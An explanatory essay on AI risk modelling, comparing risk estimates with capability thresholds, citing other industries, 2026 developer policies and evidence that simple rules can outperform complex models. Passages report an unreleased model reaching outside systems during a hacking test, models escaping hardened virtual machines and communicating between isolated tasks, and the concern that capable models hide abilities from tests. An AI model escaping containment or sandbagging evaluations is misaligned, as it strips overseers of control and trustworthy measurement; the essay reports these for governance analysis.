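Without AI, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle than spreading to other machines. (The table gives gaining administrator rights a slightly higher best estimate for the chance of success, but its range reaches much lower, which presumably pulls down the average.) With the AI of late 2025, spreading became the bigger obstacle, because AI helped more with gaining administrator rights. With the strongest hypothetical AI, breaking in became a relatively smaller obstacle, and both later steps became relatively larger ones. A firm that expects its attackers to use better AI might therefore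 spend more of its money on dividing up its internal network. This advice depends on the relative size of the estimates, so it could hold even if the dollar total is far off.

The other eight scenarios rest entirely on simulated experts. Estimated damage was higher with the AI of 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios, but fell in the two covering espionage and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that current AI would hinder skilled attackers. Part of the apparent fall also came from the way the estimates were made, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline did, which removed some of the very large losses and lowered the average.

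### Arguments for putting numbers on harm

Keller and Modarres, two engineers who wrote a history of nuclear risk assessment, observed that such assessments forced plant operators to "write down all of the assumptions involved in reactor operation". Readers of SaferAI's baseline can dispute the figure of 700 affiliates or the link between extortion and cryptography, and can recalculate the total with a different number. Verbal thresholds are harder to dispute. One of OpenAI's is whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Two reviewers may disagree about whether a model does so without finding out which fact they disagree about.

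Experts at SaferAI's workshop differed widely on whether an AI that is very good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom. Some argued that older models tended to be good or bad at everything together, while newer training methods can produce a system that excels at technical work but writes no better than before. The disagreement is useful because researchers could test the question directly. Murray and colleagues add that a number can be checked against what happens and found wrong, which isn't possible with a word like "significantly". If a model predicts ten times the usual damage and the next year's losses look normal, the modelers have to explain why.

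**Comparing safeguards.** If the other ransomware estimates stayed the same, better backups that halved the chance of a damaging encryption would halve the expected loss. Halving the cost of recovery would reduce the loss by about 40%. A developer could compare safeguards in the same way before releasing an AI model. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers have full use of the AI, since people regularly get around safeguards, but they note that the risk model could include the probability that an attacker gets such access. If a release without safeguards would add $90 million a year in damage, safeguards that kept nine gangs in ten from using the AI would reduce the added damage to about $9 million. A capability threshold can require safeguards, but it doesn't measure how much each one reduces the risk.

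The Stanford engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck modelled what would happen if heat-resistant tiles came off different parts of the Space Shuttle orbiter. They found that about 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk, and that some of the most critical tiles were not in the hottest areas. A rule to treat all tiles alike, or to start with the hottest, would have misdirected much of the inspectors' effort.

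Paté-Cornell defends probabilistic risk models in general in a 2012 article on "black swans" and "perfect storms", arguing that people use such phrases as an excuse to wait for a disaster before acting. When accident statistics are too scarce, she recommends that analysts combine what they know about the system's structure with near misses, test results and expert judgement. The analysis is meant to help people decide what to strengthen before a disaster happens, and she does not claim that it predicts accidents. Her defence is strongest for choices between safeguards, because errors common to all the options partly cancel out. It is weaker when a decision depends on the total risk, because then it matters whether anyone can know the probability of a rare disaster.

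American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. SaferAI suggests a similar approach for AI, with developers estimating the risks and regulators comparing those estimates with a limit fixed in advance. The public, through its regulators, would then decide how much harm is acceptable, rather than developers deciding it implicitly through their choice of test.

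To set such a limit, regulators need to know how much harm there is already. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes this point about capability thresholds for cybercrime. Companies and governments want to act when AI causes severe harm, but have not settled whether, say, a 10% rise in cybercrime should count. Regulators can't yet answer that question with SaferAI's models, because the nine narrow scenarios cover only part of the world's cybercrime. Murray and colleagues concede that they often narrowed a scenario to make it easier to estimate, and that covering much more of the total would take many more models.

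Another framework for AI gives up some precision in return for breadth. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), as Murray and colleagues summarise them, look systematically at what a model can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and then trace how each hazard could lead to harm with event trees and fault trees. They estimate the probability of a harmful scenario as

P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it).

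The analyst then places the likelihood in a broad band and the harm on a scale from marginal to globally catastrophic. Multiplying invented values of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.01 gives 1 in 10,000, and an analyst who was wrong by a factor of two might still choose the right band. But a safeguard that halves the risk may leave it in the same band, so the framework is less suited to comparing safeguards. Murray and colleagues also think the framework may produce more scenarios than anyone can handle.

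### Should experts estimate the parts or the total?

When SaferAI presented its method online and invited criticism, one commenter doubted that breaking the estimate into parts improved it. He suggested describing the AI system to the experts in detail and asking them directly how much damage to expect in a year. He thought analysts could learn a great deal about how a nuclear plant will fail from its structure, but much less about crime by multiplying the number of gangs by the number of attempts and by probabilities.

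He was mainly concerned about effects that such a product leaves out. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them. If losses mount, firms will defend themselves better and governments may step in. Wide access to AI might reduce damage on balance, because defenders can use it to find flaws in their own software. If AI doubled the success rate in the ransomware scenario from 6.4% to 12.8% and nothing else changed, yearly damage would rise from about $100 million to about $200 million. But each gang's ransom income would also double, and if that attracted twice as many gangs, the damage would reach about $400 million. An expert who estimates total damage directly can allow for this, at least roughly. SaferAI's experts did estimate how AI would change the number of gangs, but the model does not connect that number to profits.

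SaferAI's team replied that the experts in its workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about and agree on. It cited the expert-judgement textbook *Uncertain Judgments*, which refers to studies from 1988 to 1996 in which people estimated better when they broke a problem into parts. The team also feared that experts asked for a total would each imagine a different scenario, so that nobody could tell whether they disagreed about the facts or had misunderstood the question. A total alone also does not show which step of an attack to defend.

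The critic thought that easy agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts combine. In SaferAI's method the organisers decide how to combine them, which hides a disagreement that decision-makers ought to see. He would use narrow estimates as evidence for a broader judgement rather than derive the total from them mechanically.

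SaferAI conceded that it wasn't sure whether the benefit of asking easier questions remained once the answers were multiplied together, and that the old studies might not apply to this kind of model. It had no good answer to the suggestion that experts' differing interpretations might usefully average out, and had not tested it. It hoped to collect estimates of both the parts and the total, and to use the totals to find where its breakdown was unrealistic, but had lacked the time and money to pay experts for both.

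Multiplying many probabilities can also make the final estimate too low. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* describes this worry, sometimes called the multi-stage fallacy, about an estimate of existential risk from AI that multiplies the probabilities of several premises. People may fail to raise the probability of a later step when they assume that all the earlier ones have happened. A gang that has already broken in and gained administrator rights is probably skilled and its victim probably careless, so its next step is more likely to succeed than average. If experts set the probability of each of the nine steps in the ransomware scenario 10% too low, the final probability is about 61% too low. SaferAI asks its experts to assume that the previous step succeeded, but this helps only if they manage to do so.

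The model makes other simplifications, which its authors acknowledge. It treats the factors as statistically independent once the analyst has fixed the AI's capability. Statistical methods could link them, but experts would have to estimate the strength of every link, and SaferAI doubts that poor estimates would improve the model. The model also assumes that defences stay the same as the attackers' AI improves. Murray and colleagues defend this as a starting point because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Each step in the model either succeeds or fails completely. The method does not cover entirely new kinds of attack because they have no baseline.

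The critic is more convincing about the size of the total risk, since omitting one effect can cause a larger error than careful estimates of the other parts can prevent. SaferAI's case is stronger for choosing between safeguards, because an expert's estimate of the total doesn't show which one to choose.

Asking forecasters to estimate the total risk is practical. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 general forecasters on the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI gained several specified abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

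### Extensions and validation

GovAI's 2026 study *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* combines a model built from separate factors with experts' and forecasters' direct estimates of the totals. Researchers estimated the effect of AI enabling a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop attack code that only elite attackers can write now. The median estimate of the chance that a worm (a program that spreads by itself) would cause at least $10 billion in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and GovAI ran the survey in 2025, before Anthropic's Claude Mythos models appeared. GovAI still considers the results sufficient reason for AI companies to test for this ability. The experts disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would reduce the risk most.

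Other researchers are trying to make expert panels faster. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) replaces the human panel with language models that receive the same structured evidence, which cuts the work from months to minutes. The models' estimates correlated strongly with known benchmark results, at 0.87 to 0.95. At that speed, a developer could update a risk model for every release, which a human panel would be too slow to do. But researchers can look up benchmark results, unlike the yearly damage from an AI system. Estimates can also correlate strongly with the true values and still all be too low, which may have happened when SaferAI's simulated experts estimated quantities.

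When SaferAI presented its cyber models, it had not compared them with records of real incidents, and it asked people who hold such records to help. The comparison will be difficult even with their help, because victims often don't disclose attacks and hardly anyone records the failed ones. The method is also spreading to other risks. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, SaferAI belongs to a group that will supply the EU's AI Office with threat models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Those fields have even less incident data. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk so far. That bound does not measure how much risk a more capable AI system would add.

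## The case for combining them

A risk estimate that is too rough to decide whether to release a particular model may still be good enough to help write the rules for all models. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose using risk estimates to help set rules, and then using those rules to make release decisions. Someone, ideally a regulator, first sets a risk threshold. Analysts then use a risk model to find which abilities would take an AI system past that threshold, and which safeguards would bring the risk back below it. Those abilities become the capability thresholds. When a new model is ready, the people deciding on its release mainly test whether it has reached a capability threshold and, if so, whether the matching safeguards work.

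Most industries use risk thresholds more directly. A company estimates the risk of a project, compares it with the limit, and adds safety measures until the estimate is low enough. Koessler and colleagues would allow this for AI too, as a check in case a capability threshold turns out to be misplaced or out of date, but they would not base the decision on the estimate alone. If a model's estimated risk exceeded the limit, the company might notify its board or the regulator, or run more tests.

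They give capability thresholds the main role because test results are much less uncertain than estimates of harm. But developers who set thresholds without a risk model tend to ask whether an ability could lead to disaster, not how likely that is, so a threshold may be too strict if few criminals can get hold of the AI model or if defences have improved. A company may also be strict about one ability and lax about another without meaning to, which it would notice if it measured the risk from both in expected deaths or dollars.

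Koessler and colleagues meant this as interim advice, and thought that risk thresholds should arguably play a more direct part if estimates became more reliable. Estimates have become more reliable only in some areas. GovAI, where the three worked, has since published estimates for AI-enabled worms, but in SaferAI's ransomware model the human and simulated experts still differed by a factor of ten on some questions.

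### A worked example

Suppose society will tolerate 0.01 extra biological attacks a year as a result of a new model, or one a century, and that 50 people or groups would each make one attempt a year with its help. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The model may then raise each one's chance of success by at most

0.01 ÷ 50 = 0.0002,

or 1 in 5,000. No test measures that directly, so the analysts have to link it to something a test can detect. Say they conclude that a model which can only summarise published papers adds 0.0001 to each attacker's chance, and one which can also work out why a laboratory experiment failed adds 0.001. The first is within the limit and the second is five times over it. Troubleshooting experiments therefore becomes the capability threshold, and a developer whose model can do it needs safeguards that keep at least 80% of the attackers from using it.

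The number of attackers is probably the least certain figure here. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments have the intelligence about malicious actors while companies know what their models can do, so neither has all the inputs. The table shows how the result changes if the number of attackers is 5 or 500 instead of 50.

| Attackers | Most the model may add to each one's chance | Model that summarises papers | Model that troubleshoots experiments |
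|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.002 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 50 | 0.0002 | Acceptable | Safeguards must stop 80% of attackers |
| 500 | 0.00002 | Safeguards must stop 80% of attackers | Safeguards must stop 98% of attackers |

If the developer has planned for 50 attackers and there are really 500, a model that just meets the limit adds 0.1 attacks a year, or one a decade. If there are only 5, the limit is ten times stricter than society asked for, and the developer may needlessly hold back a useful model.

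Smaller errors in the estimate matter less. With these numbers, any estimate from 11 to 100 attackers puts the capability threshold at troubleshooting experiments, because the two abilities are so far apart. This is an advantage of turning the estimate into a rule, since the rule comes in coarse steps and moderate errors often don't change it. They do change how effective the safeguards have to be. Stopping about 9% of attackers is enough if there are 11, but 90% must be stopped if there are 100.

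The tolerated figure of 0.01 may be harder to agree on than the number of attackers. Koessler and colleagues found three ways in which regulators choose such limits. Some look at the risks people already accept, for example by driving. Most copy another industry, but for an accident that kills 1,000 people, yearly limits range across industries from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, so a regulator could justify very different limits by choosing which industry to copy. A few weigh costs against benefits. Maritime regulators used company revenue to measure how much benefit aviation delivers for each death it risks, then applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

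Whoever sets the limit also has to say what counts towards it. A limit for one year might leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A limit for one kind of attack has to be stricter than a limit for all kinds together. The regulator of American rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three.

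The trickiest choice is the baseline for measuring the risk a model adds. If a company may assume that its competitors will soon release equally dangerous models, its own model seems to add very little risk, and each competitor can reason the same way. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company could then behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

### Fixed requirements and probabilities in other industries

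*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine absolute requirements, meant to rule out particular events, with probability estimates for the wider range of risks.

Certification rules for passenger aircraft combine a numerical risk limit with a simple design rule. A system failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it, however unlikely. A manufacturer might calculate that a certain valve fails once in 100 billion flight hours, which easily meets the first requirement. It must still design the aircraft to survive the valve's failure. Nobody has 100 billion hours of records to check the calculation against, and the second requirement protects passengers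 if the calculation is wrong.

British nuclear regulators combine the two differently. They consider a plant's risk to a member of the public unacceptable if the chance of death is above 1 in 10,000 a year, and broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million. Between those limits, British safety law requires the operator to keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further measure is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. The limits are fixed, but between them somebody has to weigh costs and benefits case by case. Critics of this legal requirement find it vague and think it can discourage innovation.

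All five industries ended up combining the two despite their differences, which is some evidence for doing so, though it doesn't show that the combination made them safe. Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with only part of the improvement in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They also see an obstacle to applying absolute requirements to AI. An aircraft designer knows what each part is for and can prove that no single fault brings the aircraft down. AI developers train their models on data and cannot fully explain how they work, so they can't yet prove in the same way that a model will never do a certain thing. Touzet and colleagues want more research into AI systems that would permit such proofs. Until such systems exist, absolute requirements are easier to place on a model's surroundings, such as what it can connect to, than on its behaviour.

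They would rely more on risk estimates than Koessler and colleagues think is justified at present. Like Murray and colleagues, they would have regulators compare developers' estimates with a fixed limit. In their proposal, regulators would do this after an independent audit and before certifying a system.

### Rules and estimates in late 2026

Developers are supposed to estimate risks under European law, but their estimates can be imprecise. The EU's AI Act calls for measures against the most serious risks that take into account "their severity and probability". The code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to model how those risks could lead to harm. But the code accepts an estimate as loose as the word "moderate", as Ziosi and colleagues noted, so a company can supply an estimate that can't be used in a calculation and doesn't state how many attacks the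 company would tolerate.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the European code and a California law. It covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The company still relies on its *Preparedness Framework* for its own decisions. Under that framework, a model that reaches the High threshold can't be released until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. The company's leadership can overrule its internal safety advisers, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Reaching a threshold triggers a review, but the outcome still depends on what these people think is sufficient.

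OpenAI added stricter rules after an unreleased model got into outside computer systems during a test of its hacking abilities. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company admitted in August that its safety rules were outdated, and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it improved its safeguards. In October it announced that it would train its most advanced models without access to the live internet. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that the company cited current limits in alignment research, monitoring, and internet infrastructure security.

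"No internet access" is an absolute requirement of the kind Touzet and colleagues found elsewhere, applied to the model's surroundings. It works only if the barrier around the model holds. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company set its strongest models to attack that barrier. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine them), found new routes to the internet, and communicated between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The company strengthened its defences before it resumed training. The rule is easy to state, but a developer still has to estimate how likely a model is to get out anyway.

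**Safety cases.** *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because newly emerging abilities make it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. Touzet and colleagues add that someone writing a safety case sets out to show that one system is safe enough, and need not look for every way it could cause harm or estimate how likely each is. They would therefore use risk models as evidence within a safety case rather than replace them with one.

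OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders, and requires a review before each move. The company can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of being told to. An auditor could check that figure by timing a halt, but no one can check a standard like "sufficiently minimized".

Anthropic likewise uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with existing kinds of weapon and a higher one for help with new kinds. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Under the March 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, a model that crossed such a threshold needed stricter safeguards, and the company promised to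 pause development if it could not supply them.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two measures that don't depend on any test of a model. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable, and it has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

**Using a model to judge a rule.** The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put these measures into its model of how AI speeds up AI research (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The six-week training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait for as long as AI was rapidly accelerating research, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation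 of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The estimate for this longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

The six-week training delay happens once and leaves the company's other research running, while the two-week wait applies to each new model and keeps it out of the research that would speed up the next one. Someone comparing the two rules by length would probably have ranked them in the wrong order. The exact figures deserve less trust, and the group itself describes the uncertainty about the effect of the longer wait as high. The figures also cover only one kind of benefit. Amodei announced the training delay to give Anthropic time to improve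 security and alignment, and a model of research speed doesn't measure whether those weeks make the next system safer.

### Vague thresholds and missed abilities

One complaint about capability thresholds is that they use vague phrases, such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and leave a company to interpret them when it already has a finished model it wants to release.

Deriving the threshold from a risk model would give reviewers a definite quantity to estimate. In the invented example, troubleshooting experiments matters because it adds more than 0.0002 to an attacker's chance of success. A developer could then choose a test and a pass mark in advance. But somebody has to work out what a given score on a laboratory quiz means for a real attacker, and Touzet and colleagues say researchers still have to develop a proven link between test scores and actual risk. A precise pass mark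 based on a guess is easier to enforce than a vague phrase, but it may be no closer to the right level.

Three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of disaster from superintelligent AI, make a more serious criticism. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examine five developers' frameworks, in versions from December 2023 to March 2025. They argue that a test shows only the least a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it and a capable model may hide its abilities. Yet the frameworks assume that a model that stays below a threshold in tests is actually below it. To illustrate this, they reprint sentences from the frameworks with the qualifiers they consider missing, such as "we believe" and "we assess".

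In the worked example with 50 attackers, a model that can troubleshoot experiments adds 0.05 attacks a year if it has no safeguards. Suppose the tests fail to detect this ability one time in five. Even if the safeguards work perfectly whenever the tests do detect it, the model is expected to add 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 attacks a year, which is the most society was willing to tolerate.

Collman and colleagues also object that developers guard only against the dangers they have thought of. A threshold for one ability can miss a model that causes the same harm by another route. They suggest that a model might be able to produce an engineered pathogen if it had unusually good practical knowledge of biology, a general ability to learn new skills, or skill at long-term planning and delegation. Anthropic's framework left out highly persuasive AI because the company didn't yet understand it well enough.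 In the same document, the company promised to make a compelling case that none of the dangers it had left untested posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that failing to understand a risk is no reason to think it is small.

They propose adding the quantitative risk estimates that the developers left out. They want each company to publish its estimate of the total risk, including dangers nobody has identified, along with the reliability of its safeguards, the error rates of its tests, and the risk it is willing to accept. A company that understands the risks poorly should give very uncertain estimates, and outsiders can criticise what it publishes.

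Some of this criticism is out of date because developers have changed their rules since early 2025. OpenAI now admits that it cannot make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for reactors, which is less confident than the language Collman and colleagues quoted but still doesn't give a probability. Koessler and colleagues reply that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. That is a good reason not to let an estimate settle whether to release a model, but it doesn't justify keeping the estimate private, since publishing it would let outsiders ask why a company's capability threshold lies where it does. The two groups' main disagreement is over what to do with the estimates. Collman and colleagues would stop any approach whose estimated risk exceeded its expected benefits, and they predict that honest estimates would stop current development.

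### Fixed rules in place of safety cases

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, agrees that the estimates are poor but draws the opposite conclusion from Collman and colleagues. Westover, who also writes for the AI Futures Project, discusses proposals that would require a company to halt if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so the auditors would have to make judgements without a principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects companies to carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval.

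He also thinks such a check comes too late. A thief who steals a company's research can build a dangerous model that the company would never have released, and reviewing the company's releases does not prevent that. He compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may work more slowly than expected. For now he would prefer flat rules, such as barring companies from using AI models less than six months old for AI research, or capping the computing power they use for it.

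Flat rules of this kind avoid the argument about whether a particular model is safe, but someone still has to choose the length of the wait. Westover says that risk assessment matters for deciding how fast AI should progress, and estimates like his colleagues' for waits of 14 days and of 60 to 90 days could inform that choice. Koessler and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement, in which a risk model helps to set the rule and the rule is then applied to individual cases. The main difference is that their rule depends on a capability threshold, which works only if tests detect the ability, while a waiting period depends on a model's age, which a company can look up. However, a six-month wait also holds back models that would have done no harm.

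## When a simple rule predicts better than a complex model

A rule that uses one fact sometimes predicts harm better than a calculation that uses all the available facts, for a reason that statisticians understand well. A rule that keeps AI systems less than six months old out of AI research, for example, uses only a system's age and ignores everything that tests and records could add.

### Bias and variance

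Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, a study of bank regulation by economists and psychologists, divide the expected error of a prediction into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

When many analysts apply the same method to different samples of past cases, bias is the gap between their average prediction and the truth, and variance is how widely their predictions scatter around that average. Noise is error that no method can remove, such as faulty measurement. A fixed rule has no variance, because every analyst gets the same answer from it, but its bias may be large. A complex model usually has little bias because it can match almost any pattern. But it has many quantities to estimate, and in a small sample its estimates will fit chance patterns, which is called overfitting.

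Suppose a firm wants to predict the yearly cost of incidents with an AI agent, in millions of dollars. (These numbers are invented.) A rule of thumb is always $200,000 too low, so its bias is 0.2 and its squared error 0.04. A statistical model is right on average, but its variance is 10/*n*, where *n* is the number of past cases. Noise affects both equally and drops out of the comparison. The model is better only if

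10/*n* < 0.04, or *n* > 250.

With 100 cases the model's squared error is 0.1, two and a half times that of a rule that is certain to be wrong.

Aikman and colleagues give an example based on London temperatures. The true pattern over the year is a cubic curve, and an analyst has 30 noisy readings from it. Curves with more terms fit the 30 readings better, but the cubic predicts the whole year best. A quadratic, which cannot match the true shape, still predicts better than a curve of degree ten.

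The arithmetic of bias and variance shows that heuristics can save effort without losing accuracy. *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012) points out that psychologists had long assumed otherwise. The arithmetic doesn't show how often simple rules predict better in practice, because that depends on the size of the bias and the amount of data.

### Take-the-best, tallying and fast-and-frugal trees

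Researchers have tested a few heuristics that are precise enough for a computer to run. One of them, take-the-best, predicts which of two things scores higher on some measure. As Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, describe it, the user first ranks the available facts, or cues, by their validity:

validity = right predictions ÷ (right + wrong predictions),

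counting only the pairs in which the cue differs. The user then checks the best cue. If it favours one of the two options, the user picks that option and stops. Otherwise the user moves on to the next cue, and guesses if none of them helps. Tallying, by contrast, simply counts the cues in favour of each option.

The table shows how this works for homelessness in three American cities. A 1 means that the cue points to a higher rate.

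| Cue, from most to least valid | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Low vacancy rate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm climate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tally | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Homeless people per million | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |

Neither Chicago nor New Orleans has rent control, so take-the-best goes on to the vacancy rate and correctly picks Chicago. Between Chicago and New York, it stops at rent control and wrongly picks New York. Tallying gives the same answers for both pairs. Rent control has a validity of 0.90, so errors like the one about New York are uncommon.

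Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999) ran such a contest on 20 prediction problems, including house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates. Each problem had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. They fitted each method to a random half of the objects, then used it to compare pairs from the other half. The methods included multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighting several cues, and a heuristic called Minimalist, which works like take-the-best but checks the cues in random order.

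| Method | Cues used, on average | Correct on the half it learned from | Correct on the new half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate on the data it had learned from, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new data. Take-the-best's accuracy fell by only four, which put it ahead of regression by just three points. Regression was not the strongest possible comparison, though. Laura Martignon and Kathryn Laskey later tested a Bayesian network, a model that estimates how the cues depend on one another, on the same 20 problems. It took days of computing time and predicted slightly better than take-the-best, by up to three points on average.

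Even the ranking of cues can overfit. In a test on the populations of 83 German cities, researchers tried every possible order of nine cues and picked the one that predicted best on half the cities. On the other half, that order was less accurate than a simple ranking by validity, which ignores how the cues overlap.

Fast-and-frugal trees sort cases into two groups with a short series of yes-or-no questions, any of which can settle the case. The physicians Lee Green and David Mehr published one in 1997 for patients with a suspected heart attack. The doctor first checks the electrocardiogram for a raised ST segment. If it is there, the patient goes to intensive care. If not, the doctor asks whether chest pain is the main symptom. If it isn't, the patient goes to an ordinary bed. If it is, the doctor looks for any of a few other listed symptoms and chooses intensive care if one is present.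 Aikman and colleagues report that the tree can assign patients more accurately than logistic regression, a standard method that uses all the information to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, but one tree for one medical decision is weak evidence about decisions in general.

The test on investments used far more data. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for showing how to choose the best mix of investments from their average returns, their variability and how they move together. With 25 assets, his method requires 350 estimates, while putting an equal share into each asset, as Markowitz did with his retirement savings, requires none. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009) compared equal shares with 14 optimising methods on seven sets of data, and none of the methods was consistently better. They calculated that with 25 assets, optimisation would need more than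 3,000 months (250 years) of data to do better than equal shares.

*The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), describes a similar experiment with artificial share prices. Haldane and Madouros generated the prices from a known formula and then tried to forecast how much the prices would vary. With less than about two years of data, a simpler formula forecast better than the one that had produced the prices. The true formula forecast better only with more than 400 years of daily prices.

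### Bank failures and capital rules

A bank's capital is the owners' money that absorbs its losses. Dividing it by the bank's total assets gives the leverage ratio. Supervisors can also calculate a risk-weighted ratio, which uses more information because it first weights each type of asset by its estimated risk. Haldane and Madouros compared the two ratios for about 100 of the world's largest banks at the end of 2006, 37 of which later failed or needed government intervention. Those 37 had leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the other banks, a statistically significant difference. Risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly between the two groups.

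Aikman and colleagues published a fuller version covering 116 banks from 25 countries; 42 of the banks failed. It isn't independent confirmation, because Haldane and Madouros had used early results from the same project. For each of 11 indicators, Aikman and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best separated the banks that failed from those that survived. The best cut-off for the leverage ratio, 4.15%, flagged 74% of the failed banks and 35% of the survivors. The risk-weighted ratio separated the two groups only about half as well. The researchers chose these cut-offs knowing which of these banks had failed, so a supervisor in 2006 would probably have done worse.

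They also built a fast-and-frugal tree from four indicators:

1. If the leverage ratio is below 4.1%, flag the bank.
2. Otherwise, if the market value of its shares is below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets, flag it.
3. Otherwise, if it has borrowed less than about $177 billion from other institutions and markets, clear it.
4. Otherwise, flag it if its loans are more than 1.4 times its deposits, and clear it if not.

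The Swiss bank UBS, which later needed a rescue, had a leverage ratio of 1.7%, so the tree flags it at the first question. A regression would have let the bank's other indicators, which looked healthy, offset the low ratio. But the tree clears the American bank Wachovia at the last question. Wachovia's large holdings of risky mortgages contributed to its downfall, and none of the four questions is about mortgages.

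The tree flagged 82% of the failures and half of the survivors. Compared with the leverage ratio alone, it caught about three more failing banks and wrongly flagged 11 more sound ones. The tree is therefore worse than the ratio if the two error rates matter equally, but better once a supervisor gives missed failures about twice the weight of false alarms. Aikman and colleagues also built trees by algorithm and compared them with logistic regression on banks held back from the fitting. Regression did better with all four indicators, and the trees did better with three. The tree built by intuition did slightly better than those built by algorithm.

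Aikman and colleagues also asked how much capital a bank should hold against its company loans. The international rules of 1988, known as Basel I, required £8 of capital for every £100 of these loans. A later standardised rule required between £1.60 and £12, depending on the borrower's credit rating. A third option let banks estimate the chance of default from past data and enter it into a formula meant to set capital high enough that losses would exceed it only once in 1,000 years. The researchers simulated long histories of defaults by reshuffling ten-year blocks of real records from 1920 to 2011.

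When the formula used estimates based on the previous five years, losses exceeded capital about once in 100 years, ten times as often as intended. This never happened under the two simple rules. They required about 50% more capital, which explains some of their success, but the standardised rule still did better than the formula when scaled down to the same average capital. The formula failed because its estimates covered only five years. After a few calm years the estimated risk fell, the bank could hold less capital, and then many borrowers defaulted.

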